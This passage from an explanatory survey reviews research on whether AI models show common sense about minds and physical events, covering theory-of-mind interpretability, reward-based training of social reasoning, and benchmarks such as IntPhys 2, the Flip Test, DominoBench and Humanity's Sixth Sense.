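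Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined the list of numbers that each layer of a model outputs just before the model answers. They compared these numbers for stories that require reasoning about minds and similar stories that don't, such as a story about someone's false belief and one about a picture that contains false information. The positions where the numbers differ most are candidates for a theory-of-mind mechanism. If pragmatic reasoning uses the same mechanism, disturbing it should affect both abilities.

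They conclude from these causal experiments that they have "suggestive evidence" of shared mechanisms. This counts against the view that every success comes from a separate memorised pattern. It does not show that the shared mechanism tracks beliefs accurately, and a mechanism used for many social tasks could still give wrong answers when the bag is transparent. The models were also smaller than the best commercial ones, whose developers do not let outsiders examine them in this way.

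### Training a model to reason about people

Wu and colleagues tried to train the shortcuts out. They had noticed that models often pick an answer first and then make up reasons for it. Rewarding only correct answers would do nothing to discourage this, so Social-R1 also rewards the reasoning. In slightly simplified form, the reward is

reward = format × (w₁ × answer + w₂ × order + w₃ × content) × length

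"Answer" is for choosing the right option. "Order" is for moving from the story's social cues to their meaning, then to the person's goals and finally to a response. "Content" is for basing each step on the story. The weights w₂ and w₃ grow during training, so the model first learns to answer correctly and is then trained with increasing emphasis on reasoning properly.

The remaining factors can reduce the whole reward. "Format" checks the layout of the answer, and "length" penalises reasoning that is too short, too long or repetitive. If the share of repeated phrases, ρ, exceeds 0.1, the reward is multiplied by e^(−8(ρ − 0.1)). Repeating 30 per cent of phrases cuts the reward to about a fifth.

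Wu and colleagues trained two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 700 questions from ToMBench-Hard, then tested both on eight sets of questions, including Social IQa. The smaller model beat Llama 3.1-70B, which is more than ten times its size, on all eight. The larger one did better overall than DeepSeek-R1. Both comparisons are with older models, but they show how much training can change a small model.

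Seven hundred questions are too few to teach a network much about human life that was not already in its original training text, so the gains suggest that the models already had much of the necessary knowledge but used it badly. Some of the improvement may come from learning how such tests work. That is less likely to explain all of it, because six of the eight tests came from other researchers and were not used in training on the questions.

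No program can check whether Aunt Wang is being kind, so Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the order of the reasoning and trained a second model to judge its content. The second model agreed with human experts on 87.5 per cent of 200 comparisons, so about one in eight of its judgments would push the model being trained in a direction the experts thought wrong. All eight tests were multiple-choice, so the results cannot show whether such training would lead an agent to tell its partner about the cabinet in time.

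## Tests of current models on physical situations

The difference between answering a question and acting on the answer matters for objects as well as people. A model can say what happens to a cup that slides off a table just by describing a familiar event. To judge from a photograph whether a cup will fall, it also has to see how far the cup hangs over the edge. A robot that moves the cup must control its grip too. The 2020 claim that neural networks capture common sense about physical action could therefore be true of describing events without being true of judging photographs or controlling a robot.

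### Physical questions in words

Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, put 320 yes-or-no questions to several versions of GPT-3 and to 61 people. They asked, for example, whether a rope must be bendy and whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil. One of the largest versions scored within the human range on half of the 16 kinds of question, but was weaker on how parts and containers fit together and on qualities such as size. ChatGPT did much better on qualities but was still near the bottom of the human range on several questions about parts and containers.

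Newer models have largely overcome such weaknesses, as their scores of over 90 per cent on Global PIQA suggest. They also do well on harder written problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked six sets of physics problems and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions and grading mistakes. On the corrected sets, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 per cent of the problems at least once in four attempts. However, the writer of a physics problem has already picked out the weights and distances that matter, which a model would have to do itself in a kitchen.

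### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) present a test of 544 questions, many with pictures, that are easy for people. They started from questions that at least one of five older models had answered wrongly, and kept a question only if at least three out of four people got it right using nothing more than pen and paper. The final test has 136 families, each with one of these questions and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

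Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model gets a question right c times out of six, the probability that four of its answers, picked at random, are all correct is

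C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. With six correct answers the probability is 1, but with five it is 5/15, so a single slip costs two-thirds of the score for that question. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. On this measure the five best models averaged 86 per cent, and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.

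GPT-6.2 Astra fails the same few questions nearly every time. If its mistakes were random, its accuracy of 97.8 per cent on single tries would give it only a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly on all 16 tries (0.978¹⁶), and it did much better than that. Other models often fail the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models did badly on the same variant and made few mistakes on the other three.

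People answered only the original questions, and only once. They got 91 per cent right, which is below the best models' accuracy, but there is no human score for consistency. The test therefore shows that models are unreliable on some easy questions, but it does not show that people are more reliable overall.

It also provides little evidence about whether models have more trouble reasoning about objects than about people. Only four families test physical common sense, such as gravity, and only three test whether a model understands implied meaning, such as sarcasm. Kelly and colleagues don't report separate accuracy for either group, and there are too few families for a good comparison even if they did.

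Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, classified the wrong answers and attributed 73 per cent of them to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). A second model assigned the same cause in 84 per cent of cases. The share attributed to perception also depends on the exam's questions, 58 per cent of which come with pictures. Many of the questions with pictures require only counting things or naming colours.

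Varying how long a model reasons before it answers gives better evidence that perception is a separate weakness. More reasoning raised the consistency of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55 to 98 per cent on questions about mathematics and symbols, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on questions about vision. Perception causes most of the mistakes on this exam, although Gavrilenko and Morozova had counted image recognition among the successes of neural networks.

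### Impossible events and unfinished scenes

Gunning's plan for DARPA would have tested machines as psychologists test infants, by showing them impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,416 videos made with computer game software. Each scene has two possible and two impossible videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. In the possible videos, the ball changes course when it hits a brick, or rolls straight on when there is no brick. In the impossible videos, it passes straight through the brick, or swerves as though it had hit one when none is there. A model therefore can't get the answer from the brick alone or the ball's path alone. Other scenes test whether objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their shape and move without sudden jumps.

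Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On the main set of videos, the majority verdict of three people was right 96 per cent of the time. The best model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6. Even these scores overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best result for each model.

V-JEPA 2 predicts the next part of a video from the part before it, rather than answering questions. Bordes and colleagues treat the size of its error as a measure of surprise. Its score shows how often the error was larger for the impossible video in a pair than for the possible one. Comparing two videos is easier than judging one at a time, as people and Gemini did. An earlier version, V-JEPA, scored 98 per cent on the original IntPhys test, which used simple scenes, but only 54 per cent on the new one, whose videos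 hide objects for longer and often move the camera. V-JEPA may therefore predict that hidden objects continue to exist but lose track of them. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

V-JEPA 2 came much closer to people on Physion, a test in which viewers see about the first 1.5 seconds of a simulated scene and predict whether two objects will touch. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, added a small component to the network and trained it on about 8,000 similar scenes. The network then got 73.2 per cent of 1,200 new scenes right, against 74.2 per cent for people. But its answers differed from the human majority's on 26 per cent of the scenes, while random halves of the human group disagreed on only 5 per cent. Although the totals were almost equal, the network did better than people on scenes with linked objects (76 against 64 per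 cent) and worse on dominoes (58 against 69 per cent), which suggests different abilities.

### Perception, motion or reasoning

Models may fail these tests because they see poorly, because they learned from text that contains no record of continuous motion, or because they reason badly. Researchers can tell these causes apart by supplying what a model may lack and checking whether its errors disappear.

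*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that generate a video from a single starting picture, using pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. For example, a box stays on a table if slightly less than half of it hangs over the edge, and falls if slightly more than half does. A model has to generate the right outcome for both pictures, so guessing would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. The best of 11 models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, succeeded on 18 per cent. A model that ignores the small difference can score below chance, because it gives both pictures the same outcome and always gets one wrong. Luo and colleagues also counted unclear videos as failures, which lowers the scores further.

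Luo and colleagues then told the video models the correct outcome in words. Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 improved from 18 to 74 per cent, so it can usually draw a falling box but doesn't work out when the box should fall. To test whether the pictures contained enough information, they had an AI agent write programs to measure the objects in each picture, and it came close to the true tipping point. When they passed its measurements to a physics engine, only 4 of 761 predictions changed. In these scenes, the hard part is extracting the right measurement from the picture, and the physics that follows is easy.

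The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that a lack of motion in the training data is the main cause. Video models learn from enormous amounts of recorded motion, but Gemini 3.6 Flash, a language model that accepts pictures, did better than they did on the same starting pictures. Luo and colleagues moved objects in equal steps, only some of which crossed the tipping point. Gemini changed its prediction on 61 per cent of the steps that crossed it and 15 per cent of those that didn't. The video models changed theirs about equally often in both cases.

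Li and colleagues' results also suggest that training on video is not enough. They compared V-JEPA 2 with two networks of the same size. VideoMAEv2, also trained on video, scored 67.7 per cent on Physion, hardly more than the 66.9 per cent for DINOv2, which was trained on still images. One difference is that VideoMAEv2 learned to fill in missing pixels, while V-JEPA 2 learned to predict a more abstract description of the missing part. What a network learns to predict may therefore matter as much as the data it trains on, though three networks are too few to establish this.

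Reasoning seems to be the larger problem when an outcome depends on several steps. *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) contains 427 pairs of drawings of chain reactions with ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on the spiked arm of a seesaw, above a person called C. The stone counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 squares wide in one picture and 1.5 in the other. With the narrower counterweight, the arm comes down and its spikes hit C, but with the wider one the seesaw doesn't tip. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

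Across all the pairs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were right 75 per cent of the time about the person whose fate differed between the two pictures. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and four Claude models scored 57 to 61. Ferrara then gave the models different kinds of help:

- Exact coordinates in place of the picture made little difference. On a smaller set of 124 pictures, three Claude models scored 57 to 59 per cent with pictures and 60 to 64 per cent with coordinates.
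- A hint about which step would decide the outcome clearly helped only one of those three models.
- A written-out calculation for that step raised the four Claude models to between 82 and 86 per cent on the full set.

The seesaw calculation compares turning effects, which are weights multiplied by their distances from the pivot. Ferrara tells the model that the empty seesaw holds its arm up with a turning effect of about 1.85. If a ball of weight 1 landed 2 squares from the pivot, its turning effect would be 2, which is enough to tip the seesaw.

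Ferrara concludes that models cannot work out from the picture the number that decides the outcome. Misreading the picture is an unlikely explanation, since giving the models coordinates hardly helped. Giving them calculations did help, but the improvement may not be entirely about reasoning, because the calculations also supplied quantities that a still picture cannot show, such as the speed of an arriving ball. Nobody has measured how people do on these scenes. Many would probably be unsure whether the seesaw tips, and if so, the question requires more than common sense.

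The two studies' findings differ because they used different kinds of scenes. In the Flip Test, a single visible measurement often decides what happens, so reading it correctly is most of the task. In DominoBench, the chain has three to five parts, and the model must work out how fast things are moving when they reach the part that decides the outcome. *PhysVista* (2026) also found that models were relatively good at perceiving physical states, and had most trouble predicting how a scene would develop or would have developed in other circumstances.

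Better perception helps some models far more than others. *Lost in Perception* (2026) examined physics problems that models had failed because they misread the picture. With a better description of the picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61 per cent of them, but Llama 4 Maverick solved only 7 per cent. In *Pixels to Principles* (2025), people distinguished plausible videos from implausible ones 80 per cent of the time, while no model exceeded 54 per cent. The models' image-processing parts did represent the difference, but their language-producing parts often failed to use it.

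### Handling objects

Besides making correct predictions, a robot has to deal with friction, weight and softness that a picture may not reveal, and correct its grip when something slips. But it can also learn from touch, for example by nudging a cup to see whether it is stable. Scores on pictures and videos therefore don't show how well robots handle unfamiliar household objects. Measuring that requires tests of manipulation, such as *IMBench* (2026).

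The Flip Test includes two video models designed for robotics, VPP2 and LingBot-Video, and both scored below chance. A robot that used one of them to predict the results of its actions would have little warning that a box was about to tip over the edge of a table. This is a reason to be cautious about planning with such models, but a robot may have other ways to avoid the accident, such as always putting boxes down well away from the edge.

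### Physical and social questions in the same test

Claude Opus 4.7 got 93 per cent of Chen and colleagues' social stories right, while the newer Opus 5.5 scored 61 per cent on DominoBench. The 32-point difference is not a reliable comparison of social and physical common sense, because the stories were written, whereas DominoBench shows chain reactions in pictures. Ferrara also deliberately placed every DominoBench scene close to a tipping point. People got 76 per cent of the stories right, but there is no human score for the chain reactions.

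A model's score also depends on how the test counts successes. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 55.6 per cent of the videos of possible and impossible events correctly, one at a time. If a success required judging both videos in a pair correctly, the same ability would give a score of 31 per cent (0.556²), assuming its mistakes were independent.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of these problems by using one format for both kinds of question. Its test has 522 questions about photographs and silent videos. One physical question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and one social question is why somebody stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another model checks whether each answer contains everything required. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with averages calculated from the published scores of all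 25 models.

| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical and spatial questions | 94.9 | 53.6 | 32.6 |
| Social questions | 89.1 | 46.1 | 24.4 |
| Difference | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Models did worse on the social questions than on the physical ones, as Gavrilenko and Morozova would have expected, but so did people. The models were far behind people on both. GPT-6 Astra was 41 points behind on physical questions and 43 points behind on social ones, a difference so small that a different choice of questions could easily reverse it. Four of the 25 models, three of them from Google, did better on social questions than on physical ones.

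Weak perception also explains many of the social mistakes. In questions about what somebody thinks or wants, Guo and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of failures to missing a decisive visual cue, 22 per cent to misidentifying a person, object or role, and 23 per cent to misjudging the intention. The programs given the PHASE animations had a similar problem when they mistook a tug-of-war for teamwork.

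Guo and colleagues also let some models use software tools to inspect the pictures and videos more closely. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31 to 51 per cent, with gains of 18 points on social questions and 15 on physical ones. Across the four combinations of model and tools, the models missed fewer cues and misidentified fewer people. But they confused objects that overlap in a flat picture with objects that line up in space almost as often (101 times, down from 102), because enlarging a photograph does not show how far away things are.
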